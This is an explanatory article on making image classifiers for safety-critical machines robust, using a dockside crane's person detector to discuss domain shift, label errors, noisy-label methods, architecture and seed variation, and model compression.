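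Another approach uses matched scans, in which several machines scan the same piece of tissue. Any difference between the scans must come from the equipment, so a developer can train the model to ignore it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this made every model it tested more robust across centres. It also cites a study in which a new scanner left AUROC largely unchanged but shifted calibration. If a new camera halved every score for *person*, the scores would keep the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but a crane set to stop at 0.20 would no longer stop for a person whose score fell from 0.30 to 0.15.

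### Groups with few training images

A classifier can also fail for people who rarely appear in its training set, even if it works well on average. Suppose 5% of the people on the quay belong to such a group, and the network misses 20% of them but only 1% of everyone else. It misses 1.95% of people overall, which may look acceptable. But more than half of those misses come from the small group, whose members are 20 times as likely to be missed as everyone else.

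*WILDS* includes a satellite land-use dataset with far fewer pictures from Africa than from the Americas, so it scores a network by its accuracy in the worst region instead of the average. The training pictures date from before 2013 and the test pictures from 2016 or later, so the dataset combines uneven coverage with change over time. For a task on written comments, *WILDS* similarly uses the worst accuracy across eight demographic groups, because earlier classifiers had learned to associate mentions of certain groups with abuse. Both tests give only indirect evidence about how an image classifier treats people in front of a machine.

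Balancing the labels does not solve the problem, because a training set can contain equal numbers of *person* and *empty* images while nearly all the people in it are men in yellow jackets. To find out which groups the classifier misses more often, the developer has to record relevant characteristics of the people in the test set and calculate the miss rate for each group. Showing that the rate for one group is below 1% requires about 300 independent images of that group without a miss, by the 3/n rule.

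### Bridging two sources with IFMix

Domain adaptation means adjusting a classifier trained on a source, such as the old port, to work on a target, such as the new one. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu's IFMix is for developers who have many labelled source images and a few labelled target images. It creates artificial images between the source and target images and moves gradually from source to target.

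First, the method picks a source image $x^s$ and a target image $x^t$ with the same label, for example a docker at each port. It makes two versions of each. A low-pass filter blurs the image and keeps broad shapes and colours, while a high-pass filter keeps edges and fine detail. The method then blends the two low-pass versions:

$$x^{\text{low}} = (1-H)\,\text{Low}(x^s) + H\,\text{Low}(x^t)$$

It blends the high-pass versions in the same way. Since both originals show a docker, the blended images keep the label *person*.

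The ratio $H$ is the weight given to the filtered target image when it is blended with the filtered source image. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the source and 0.8 in the target, an $H$ of 0.25 gives 0.35. In the smaller experiments, $H$ began at 0.05 and rose by 0.05 after every ten passes through the training data. By the end of the 200 passes, the images came entirely from the target.

One network trains on the low-pass blends and another on the high-pass blends. After they have trained separately for a while, the method adds a loss based on their average score for the correct label, which pulls them towards the same answer. If the correct label is *person* and the networks give it 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the extra loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At inference, the system averages the two networks' scores.

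Bakhshi Germi tested IFMix on three public benchmarks, labelling 5% of the target images and testing on the remaining 95%.

| Benchmark | Change of source | Best earlier method | IFMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Online shop, digital camera and webcam | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures and photographs | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| VisDA-2017 | Computer-generated images to real ones | 90.1% | 91.8% |

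These gains of 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points are weak evidence that filtering and blending help. IFMix used labelled target images, whereas the methods it was compared with generally do not. Bakhshi Germi took the other methods' results from their own papers and gave no margins of error. A fairer test would simply retrain an ordinary network with the same 5% of labels and measure its accuracy.

The largest gain also comes mainly from a single class. On VisDA-2017, IFMix recognised 88.0% of the images of people, compared with 72.7% for the best earlier method overall. This difference accounts for three-quarters of the 1.7-point gain, but two other earlier methods did slightly better on people than IFMix. Trucks remained difficult, with IFMix recognising 61.8% of them.

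The approach suits a port that can photograph the new quay before the crane starts work. Labelling a few hundred images costs little compared with an accident. But IFMix needs examples of every label from the target, and it prepares the classifier only for the conditions in those examples.

### More sensors and regular retraining

Bakhshi Germi's remedy is to combine several kinds of sensor and retrain periodically. His example is a car that detects objects with a camera and a laser scanner, and locates itself with satellite positioning and motion sensors. Abrecht and colleagues also list sensor fusion as a countermeasure because it can help with unstable predictions and estimating uncertainty. Neither work includes an experiment on how well sensor fusion withstands a change of site.

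The argument for a second sensor is strongest when the change affects only one of them. A laser scanner measures distance, so orange overalls would hardly affect it. Suppose the camera misses 1% of people at the old port and 10% at the new one, while the laser misses 5% at both. If their misses are independent, the share of people missed by both rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. Combining the sensors makes the crane much safer at either port, but the move still increases the risk tenfold. If the new owner mounts both sensors higher on the crane, both may miss more people.

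Retraining can also make a classifier less accurate. Jeon and colleagues simulated regular updates at 20 camera-trap sites. They divided each site's pictures into periods of about a month or longer, retrained BioCLIP 2 on all labelled pictures so far, and tested it on the next period. The straightforward version of this procedure reduced accuracy at all 20 sites. Average accuracy, with each species weighted equally, fell from 75.8% without retraining to 53.2%, and at one site it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

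One cause was an imbalance between species. On average, the two most common made up about 71% of a site's pictures, so retraining favoured them and made the model worse at recognising the rest. The other cause was that animals and vegetation changed from one period to the next.

A more careful procedure raised the average to 82.2%. It changed only a small set of added weights and left the original network alone. It also used a loss that takes account of the number $n_c$ of training images for each label:

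$$L = -\ln\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{z_c}}$$

Suppose a training set has 10 pictures of people and 900 of empty ground, and a picture of a person gets equal raw scores for both labels. The ordinary loss would be 0.69, but this loss is 4.5, so training raises the score for *person* much more strongly. In a related test, each change alone gave a gain of less than one percentage point, but the two together gave a substantial gain. Even so, accuracy at five of the 20 sites was lower than without any retraining.

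The crane's classifier has three labels, and people appear in its images every day, so it may suffer less from imbalance than a camera trap's does. The results are still a good reason to test each new version against the old one before release, on recent images and on older ones from other seasons. This check is not sufficient either. Jeon and colleagues note that the next period may resemble an earlier season more than the most recent one, so the newest version is not always the best. They also tried to predict from confidence scores or image features whether an update would help, but did about as well as random guessing.

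### When the next change is unknown

In most of these experiments, researchers introduce a kind of change they already know. The results can be misleading, as Hua and Zhou (2026) show in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*. They recoloured images from one public dataset to imitate the staining of five laboratories, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Their own method was the best of ten, with an average AUROC of 0.906. They then tested the trained networks on images of 150 patients from other institutions, and every method fell to the level of random guessing.

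The main obstacle was scale rather than colour. The new images covered a different-sized area of tissue, so cells appeared at a different size, and recolouring had not prepared the networks for that. A pathology foundation model narrowed the gap for simulated staining but not for scale. A crane developer could make the same mistake by training for the new camera's colours when its higher mounting, which makes people look smaller, matters more.

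Measuring how different the new images look may not reliably predict a loss in performance. Aubreville estimated the difference between scanners with a measure related to the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but the estimate did not reflect the loss in performance. A staged test is most informative when the classifier fails it, because the developer then knows at least one change that the classifier cannot handle. Passing shows only that it can handle that particular change at about the strength tested.

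## Label audits and experiments with wrong labels or too few images

Images taken at the right quay with the right camera are of little use if their labels are wrong or there are too few of them. Bakhshi Germi's third concern, the insufficient or noisy dataset, covers both problems. Datasets don't come with a count of wrong labels, so researchers have to audit them by relabelling some or all of the images.

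### Audits of well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets, six of them image sets. Checking every image by hand would have cost too much, so they used a network to find images whose labels might be wrong. Their method estimates the number of wrong labels from the network's scores and the given labels. It then flags that many images, starting with those where the score for the given label falls furthest below the highest score for any other label. Five paid online workers reviewed each flagged image, and its label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

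On average, 51% of the flagged labels the workers checked were wrong. An estimated 0.15% of labels were wrong in MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.5% in CIFAR-10, 5.8% in ImageNet and 10% in QuickDraw (sketches). The average over all ten test sets was 3.3%.

These estimates are low because the workers saw only the images that the network had flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of the unflagged ImageNet images, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the dataset to about 20%. However, in more than half of these cases the given label was correct and another label also applied. Excluding such images, the experts' figures give an error rate of about 9%.

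In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as a test set. Seven trained annotators marked every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes.

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, and the original matches it | 28,685 | 57.4% |
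| Several valid labels, and the original is one of them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Original label wrong, another label valid | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| No valid label in the list | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12% of the original labels are therefore wrong. Error rates vary just as widely among datasets gathered from the web for research on noisy labels. The usual estimates are about 8% for Animal-10N, which has images of easily confused animals, and 20% for Food-101N, which has images of dishes.

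### Mistakes, several valid labels and ambiguous images

A label is plainly mistaken when it names something other than what the image shows. One ImageNet photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Someone with enough knowledge and time can correct mistakes like this.

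An image with several valid labels needs a rule for choosing one. A photograph of a desk may show a computer mouse, a keyboard and a telephone, but ImageNet gives it a single label, which often reflects the search term used to find the picture. If a dockworker stands beside a truck, *person* and *vehicle* are both correct, but the developer of the crane's classifier should instruct labellers to choose *person*, because missing a person is the more dangerous error.

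Some images do not contain enough information for anyone to be sure of the label. The online workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels, and for 598 of these no alternative won a majority. Careful audits can also disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new ImageNet labels with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agreed for only 86% of the images on whether the original label was right. Giving a definite label to a dark shape that may or may not be a docker hides this uncertainty. It would be better to record the disagreement and keep such images out of the count of clear errors.

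### What wrong labels do to a test result

If 8% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 92%, because its correct answers on the mislabelled images count as errors. A classifier that scores 95% on the same test must have matched the wrong label on at least 3% of the images.

On ImageNet, EVA-02, the most accurate of ten networks that Volkov and colleagues tested, matched the original labels on 91.3% of the images that have a valid label. A perfect classifier could match at most 91.4%. But by the new labels, EVA-02 was wrong on 8.6% of these images. The published figures imply that it repeated the original label on at least 1,300 (about a third) of the 4,150 images where that label was wrong and another was valid. It presumably learned to do this from similar mistakes in the training labels.

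Wrong test labels can also make a less accurate network score higher than a better one. When Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on ImageNet, correcting the test labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a new label, the correction moved the large network NASNet from first to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. If such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 in overall accuracy.

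This reversal comes partly from how they chose the images. They used a ResNet-50 to flag labels that might be wrong, and counted a label as corrected only when the workers preferred that network's alternative. The set therefore favours networks that tend to agree with ResNet-50. The reversal is still good evidence that a network can score highly by learning the labellers' habits.

Wrong labels limit how low a failure rate a safety test can demonstrate. Suppose the crane's network must miss fewer than one person in 1,000, but 1% of the test images labelled *person* show an empty quay. A perfect network would appear to miss ten people in 1,000. The developer can inspect those ten images and find that the labels are wrong, but this check will not reveal dockers in images that both the labeller and the network called *empty*.

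The labels of images that networks get wrong deserve particular suspicion. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. The label was wrong for 61% of these, compared with 11.1% of all images. Guo's figures imply that this group contained about 21% of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A developer who builds a difficult test from the network's failures will therefore collect many wrong labels. Discarding all the failures would be worse, because some may show cases the network most needs to learn, such as a docker in a dark raincoat.

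### Experiments that corrupt the labels on purpose

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training set perfectly by memorizing the label of each image, but they did no better than guessing on new images. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the labels are correct.

Real label errors are not random, and researchers distinguish three patterns. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, define them by the probability of the given label $\tilde y$ when the true label is $y$ and the image is $x$. With evenly spread noise at rate $\delta$ and $K$ labels, each wrong label has the same probability:

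$$P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i) = \frac{\delta}{K-1}, \qquad j \neq i$$

With class-dependent noise, the probability that an image gets a particular wrong label depends on its true class and the class it is mistaken for. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or angle. With image-dependent noise, the probability $P(\tilde y \mid x, y)$ that an image $x$ of true class $y$ gets the label $\tilde y$ also varies from one image to the next, as when doctors disagree more often about a difficult scan.

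Label errors can do more damage when they are concentrated in one kind of image. Suppose the crane's training set has 10,000 images of people, 100 of which are wrongly labelled *empty*, and 120 of the 10,000 show a docker crouching in dark clothing. If the errors are spread evenly, about one of those 120 images has a wrong label. If all 100 errors fall among them, only 20 are still labelled *person*. A network that gives all 120 images the same score would then minimise its loss on them by scoring *person* at 20/120, or about 0.17. The crane stops at 0.20, so it would not stop for a docker in this position and clothing.

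In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured such a difference on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images in nine classes. To create image-dependent noise, they drew each wrong label according to another network's scores for the image, so it was usually a plausible mistake. The table shows how accurately networks trained in the ordinary way classified clean test images.

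| Wrong training labels | Pattern | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Even | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| 20% | Image-dependent | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 50% | Even | 93.8% | 52.3% |
| 50% | Image-dependent | 76.6% | 56.5% |

Even 50% random label noise does little harm at first, because the right label is still about eight times as common as any single wrong one. Plausible mistakes give similar images the same wrong label, so the network learns them as if they were true. The network first learns patterns that many images share, then memorises individual wrong labels, which lowers accuracy towards the end of training.

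Stopping early avoids much of this damage. When Ma and colleagues chose the stopping point using a validation set that also had noisy labels, ordinary training reached 93.0% accuracy with even noise and 76.3% with image-dependent noise. More elaborate methods did better with image-dependent noise. For example, DivideMix, which treats images with suspicious labels as unlabelled, peaked at 92.3%. But the methods compared did much worse at very high noise rates and on datasets with real labelling errors.

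Islam and colleagues produced image-dependent label errors by degrading pictures and using four networks' answers as labels. At noise rates of about 10% and 20%, these errors did similar damage to those from an older method, which used imperfect networks to label clean pictures. At higher rates, DivideMix and Co-Teaching, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed in ways that they did not with a similar amount of the older noise. One likely reason is that severe degradation led the networks to give pictures from many classes the same wrong label. Blur, for example, often increased the share of pictures labelled *cat*.

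### A network that rewrites its training labels

Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu's method for noisy labels needs a small set of images with checked labels. After each pass through the training data, it tests the network on this clean set and keeps track of the best version so far. The best version then scores every training image. If $C_M$ is its highest score and $C_N$ is its score for the image's current label, the method computes

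$$P = \left|\ln C_M - \ln C_N\right|$$

and replaces the label when $P$ reaches a threshold. Suppose a picture has the label *empty*, and the network gives *person* 0.90 and *empty* 0.05. Then $P$ is 2.9, and with a threshold of 2 the label becomes *person*. If the scores were 0.60 and 0.30, $P$ would be 0.7 and the label would stay. Training continues on the revised labels. Whenever a pass changes no labels, the threshold drops slightly.

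On CIFAR with artificial label errors, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 1.57 percentage points. Some of these errors were concentrated on hard images. In one version, the base probability of swapping the two most likely labels was $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 - f_2)^2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the scores that a network trained on clean data gave those labels. This probability is 0.495 for an image with scores of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.095 for one with scores of 0.95 and 0.05.

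The gain almost disappeared with real labelling errors:

| Dataset | Best alternative | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-10N | 83.4% | 84.5% |
| Food-101N | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Clothing1M | 74.8% | 75.1% |

The average improvement here of 0.06 points is too small to matter. The method also had an advantage in the artificial tests because it used clean labels for 10% of the training data to choose its best network. Bakhshi Germi describes this use of clean data as the main difference from earlier methods. Giving the other methods the same clean labels would show how much of the gain comes from relabelling.

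### How the loop can entrench its own errors

Suppose the training set has 40 pictures of dockers crouching in dark raincoats, 25 of them correctly labelled *person*. The network has also trained on thousands of frames of empty wet asphalt, and it scores these dockers 0.90 for *empty* and 0.08 for *person*. $P$ is then 2.4, so the method changes the 25 correct labels to *empty*. In the next pass, all 40 pictures are labelled *empty*, and the network becomes more confident in its mistake.

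Bakhshi Germi's method includes some safeguards. A high initial learning rate, meaning large adjustments to the weights, helps the network reach a useful accuracy before it memorises errors. The method also averages the scores of several good, recent networks, so that a single over-confident network has less influence. But averaging does not help if they all fail on the same kind of image. The clean set may not help either. If it has 1,000 images and two show a docker in a dark raincoat, missing both lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which a small improvement elsewhere can outweigh. The falling threshold adds to the risk, because later changes need less evidence.

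In the ImageNet audit, the network flagged 5,440 labels. Replacing all of them with its preferred alternative would have corrected 1,428 labels and overwritten 2,524 that the workers accepted. A stricter threshold should do better, but these results are a strong reason to have a person approve each change that could affect safety, especially a change from *person* to *empty*.

Someone may also insert wrong labels deliberately, which is called data poisoning. An attacker could add 200 pictures of dockers with a particular sticker on their helmets, all labelled *empty*. The network may then fail to detect anyone with that sticker but still recognise everyone else, so its accuracy on a clean test set would barely change. The relabelling method would probably leave the poisoned labels unchanged, because they match the network's predictions. It is safer to restrict who can add images, record where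 each one came from and check samples from every supplier by hand.

### Too few images

A network trained on a small dataset may memorise the few examples, even if every label is correct. The easiest countermeasure is augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing images. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) lists simple versions such as flipping, cropping, rotating and changing the colours. Erasing random patches can prepare a network for partly hidden objects.

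Augmentation works only if the label still fits the altered image. Cropping can remove a dock worker from a picture labelled *person*, and strong darkening can make him invisible. As Islam and colleagues lowered the contrast of one photograph, the dog in it gradually came to look like a black cat. Augmentation also adds no new people. Twenty versions each of 50 photographs make 1,000 training images, but they still show only 50 scenes.

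Artificial images can add variety that the original photographs lack. A simulator can place a docker under the crane in the rain without endangering anyone, and the correct label is known because the simulator placed him there. Labels are less reliable when the images come from a generator trained on existing photographs, since it can reproduce their labelling errors. A network trained on either kind of artificial image still has to work on real ones, which Houben and colleagues call a core challenge. Even IFMix, which also used some labelled real images, performed poorly on real trucks.

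Developers with a limited labelling budget can also use active learning, in which a person first labels the images on which the network is least confident. Houben and colleagues report significant gains in image classification but say that the studies were mostly academic. The method can also miss dangerous errors. If the network confidently labels an image of a docker *empty*, the method will not select that image. Some of the budget should therefore go to randomly chosen images and to images of situations that safety engineers consider dangerous.

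### Labelling in rounds and adding artificial images

There is a strong case for Bakhshi Germi's repeated labelling rounds when people do the checking. Volkov and colleagues expected good instructions and trained annotators to be enough, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They revised the definitions as they worked, then began a second round to check the earlier labels.

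A model can help annotators notice what they overlooked. On difficult images where the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the annotators' labels, they accepted the model's answer about half the time, so people should still make the final decision. Seeing the model's answer may also influence annotators, so for the crane's test set it would be safer to have people label each image first.

The evidence for using artificial images is weaker, and depends on how closely they match the site. A developer can test whether they help by training the network with and without them and comparing the results on real images with checked labels. This comparison needs a clean test set, so that is the first thing to pay for. Northcutt and colleagues also recommend high-quality test labels, even when the budget allows only lower-quality training labels.

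## Controlled comparisons of network architectures

Once a developer has clean test labels, they can train several networks on the same images and compare them. Bakhshi Germi's fourth concern is an ill-matched architecture, a network whose inherent weaknesses make it a poor fit for the task. He includes poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. Such choices can lead to overfitting, over-confidence or training that fails to converge.

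### What shrinking the image removes

The clearest mismatch arises when the image is resized, before the network runs. Suppose the crane's camera records frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and a dock worker at the far end of the quay is 54 pixels tall and 20 wide. Many classifiers accept images of 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing the frame to fit leaves him 11 pixels tall and about two wide, and training cannot restore the lost detail.

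A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels divides the small image into 196 patches, and the whole dock worker can fit inside one of them. Doubling the width and height of the input gives 784 patches. Because the network relates every patch to every other, the number of pairs rises sixteenfold, from 38,416 to 614,656. At ten frames a second, the crane's processor has a tenth of a second for each frame. Cutting the frame into overlapping tiles also preserves detail, but the network must run once per tile.

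People also struggle to recognise tiny objects. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every object in each ImageNet picture, but dropped this plan because objects a few dozen pixels across were recognisable only from context and after zooming in.

They also cut out each labelled object and tested networks on the crops, which covered a third of the original picture on average.

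| Network | Whole pictures | Object crops |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 58.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 63.7% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 59.7% |

The network that was most accurate on whole pictures ranked fourth on crops. The crops include many small objects and remove the surroundings, so the test does not separate the effect of object size from the effect of missing surroundings. The networks were also trained on different data. Still, a developer whose camera must find small figures on a wide quay should not choose a network by its accuracy on whole ImageNet pictures.

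The loss can also be poorly suited to the task. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the usual loss ignores how severe an error is, and changing the architecture does not fix this.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network has small filters, so it combines distant parts of an image only after several layers. A transformer can relate distant patches from the first layer, but it has to learn which relations matter.

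*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers to find out whether this difference affects more than accuracy. It compared convolutional networks with transformers of nearly the same size and, separately, networks trained on ImageNet with similar ones trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The last two columns below show how much of its ordinary accuracy a network kept on corrupted pictures and on pictures in other styles, such as sketches.

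| Networks | Accuracy | Kept on corrupted pictures | Kept on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, matched by size | 81% | 62% | 54% |
| Transformers, matched by size | 81% | 69% | 62% |
| Convolutional, ImageNet | 82% | 67% | 60% |
| Convolutional, ImageNet-21k | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Transformers, ImageNet | 81% | 69% | 61% |
| Transformers, ImageNet-21k | 84% | 75% | 69% |

Each pair of rows uses its own selection of networks, so only comparisons within a pair are fair. Transformers matched convolutional networks on accuracy and were more robust. Training transformers on more data improved robustness by about as much as switching from convolutional networks to transformers did. For convolutional networks, the extra data had no effect on pictures in other styles, and the gain on corrupted pictures was not statistically significant.

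Hesse and colleagues urge caution about their comparison of architectures because they used published networks and could not control every difference in training. Their overall ranking also gives little reason to prefer transformers in general. The top five were three transformers and two convolutional networks, and all five were trained partly on unlabelled images.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

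Training begins with random weights and usually presents the images in random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) asked how much the choice of seed matters. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images but may behave differently elsewhere.

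"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. It also trained 30 versions of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. These all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed and the method of setting initial weights for the final training on ImageNet. It then ran stress tests, which measure how well a network handles a particular kind of change. One used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The others used artificial corruptions at their highest strength.

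| Test pictures | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the spread was more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. If accuracy on pixelated pictures follows a normal distribution, 95% of the copies fall between about 15% and 24%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures or on other corruptions gave little indication of which copies would do well on a given one. The seed mattered much less for changes in brightness and for ObjectNet. Pretraining on more pictures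 raised the average accuracy but did not remove the spread.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training images and the intended task. In one skin cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Using the marks helps any network do well on those images, so changing the random seed should not help. With underspecification, a good solution fits the training images, but worse solutions fit them equally well.

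D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medical classifiers. Ten networks for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had almost the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Ten skin classifiers also varied in accuracy by skin type, but for most types the variation was consistent with chance. The exception was type IV (p = 0.03), though they call that analysis exploratory.

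These results also weaken many comparisons of architectures. Suppose a developer trains one network of each type, and the second scores three points higher on pixelated pictures. If each type has a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so the seed alone could easily explain the gap. To compare the two designs, the developer needs several runs of each.

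### Networks compressed for small devices

A processor on a crane or inside a medical device may be too slow or have too little memory for a large network. Pruning can reduce these demands by setting the least important weights to zero, and quantisation can do so by storing each weight with fewer bits.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) trained 30 ImageNet networks for each level of compression. It then tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed by significantly more or less than the average.

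| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.5% | 119 |

Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points but shifted accuracy on 170 classes. Some classes did relatively better, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. In a test of 10,000 crane images, a 0.8-point drop means 80 more errors. If all 80 were on pictures of crouching dockers, and the test contained only 100 such pictures, the average would hide an 80-point drop in accuracy on them.

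With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes should cross the threshold by chance, so the table's counts for 16-bit weights and light pruning give almost no evidence of real shifts. The count for half-pruned networks is well above 50.

Hooker and colleagues also identified pictures for which the most common answer differed between the compressed and uncompressed networks. They found 5,136 among the 50,000 test pictures at 90% pruning and 2,193 at 50%. However, they found 2,019 even with 16-bit weights, which hardly alter the calculation. Most of those 2,019 probably reflect random differences between separately trained groups of networks, the same variation D'Amour and colleagues measured.

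The affected pictures were already hard for uncompressed networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, 20% of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% of the affected pictures showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Labelling problems therefore explain some of the apparent damage, but some pictures are also hard because of what they show, such as a docker half hidden behind a truck.

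Quantisation rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step $s$. In a common version with $b$ bits,

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

If the largest weight is 0.7, the quantization step is 0.0055 with eight bits and 0.1 with four. A weight of 0.04 rounds to 0.039 with eight bits and to zero with four.

Results from *FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026), which quantised classifiers of skin images, fit this arithmetic. Quantising to eight bits made little difference. At four bits, the accuracy of TinyViT, a small transformer, fell from 56.3% to 3.0% on one dataset, which any test would reveal. On another dataset, DeiT-Tiny kept its average accuracy of about 81%, but the gap between the best and worst groups, when patients were grouped by recorded sex, grew from 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points.

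Woergaard and Selvan's own method gives sensitive parts of the network more bits. At an average of 4.1 bits, it brought TinyViT back to 53.6%. Some of that recovery may come from extra training, because the method included ten more passes through the training data, which the plain four-bit networks did not get.

Compression can also make a network less robust with little effect on its accuracy on the ordinary test. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reduced DeiT-small to four bits. The network's accuracy fell by 0.9 points on clean pictures and by 5.6 points, from 39.5% to 33.8%, on pictures with very low contrast. A small trained correction recovered 2.7 points of the low-contrast loss, but less than half a point under each of three kinds of noise. ResNet-50 seemed almost unaffected, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so most of its weights had not been compressed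 to four bits. Developers should therefore run every safety test on the compressed network that will be deployed.

### Small networks, pretrained encoders and vision-language models

A developer who starts from a foundation model can use a pretrained image encoder to supply features for a small classifier, or give a general vision-language model the image and a list of labels and have it answer in words.

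On ImageNet with corrected labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%, the best result among the general models that Volkov and colleagues tested, compared with 91.4% for EVA-02. GPT-5.4 had no special training for the test and newer models have replaced it, so the gap may be smaller now.

A model's score also depends on how researchers interpret its answers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, on ImageNet. Given all 1,000 labels, the model scored 52.8% when an answer had to match a label exactly, and 62.8% when the researchers replaced each answer outside the list with the closest label. It scored 70.6% when it named the object freely and the researchers matched its answer to a label afterwards. Answers outside the list should be rarer with the crane's three labels, but the developer still has to decide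 what the crane does when one occurs.

General models do worst on specialised classes. In *BananaVLM* (2026), the best of several Gemini models identified 42.4% of banana diseases, while a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 800 labelled pictures scored about 50 points higher. Both are vision-language models, so the gain probably comes more from the training pictures than from the architecture. The paper's claim that no amount of general pretraining can supply such knowledge is too strong, because the Gemini models it tested were not the latest. The gap can be even wider on pixel-level work. In *MarrBench* (2026), a network built for retinal images scored 97.5, while the best general agent scored 18.8.

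Pretrained encoders are a strong choice when labelled images are scarce. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (Islam, 2026) added new classes to a system that locates and labels objects, using five labelled images per class. The F1 scores below count an object as found only if both its position and label are correct.

| New classes | Retraining part of the detector | Small classifier on fixed features |
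|---|---|---|
| Sedan models | 58 | 95 |
| Gulls and terns | 23 | 66 |
| Cat breeds | 39 | 91 |
| Aircraft variants | 21 | 33 |
| Ships seen from above | 12 | 30 |

The small classifier had an advantage, because Islam chose the best of seven versions using the test labels. Even so, the gaps are large. Retraining was also unstable. Choosing the best of three random orders of the training images raised the sedan score from 58 to 71.

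Fixed features do not suit every task, as the ship results show. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, networks with fixed pretrained features and a new final layer were less accurate than ordinary supervised networks (75% against 81%) and relied more on the background. Networks that were fully retrained after such pretraining reached 84%. Full retraining is therefore worth trying with thousands of labelled crane images.

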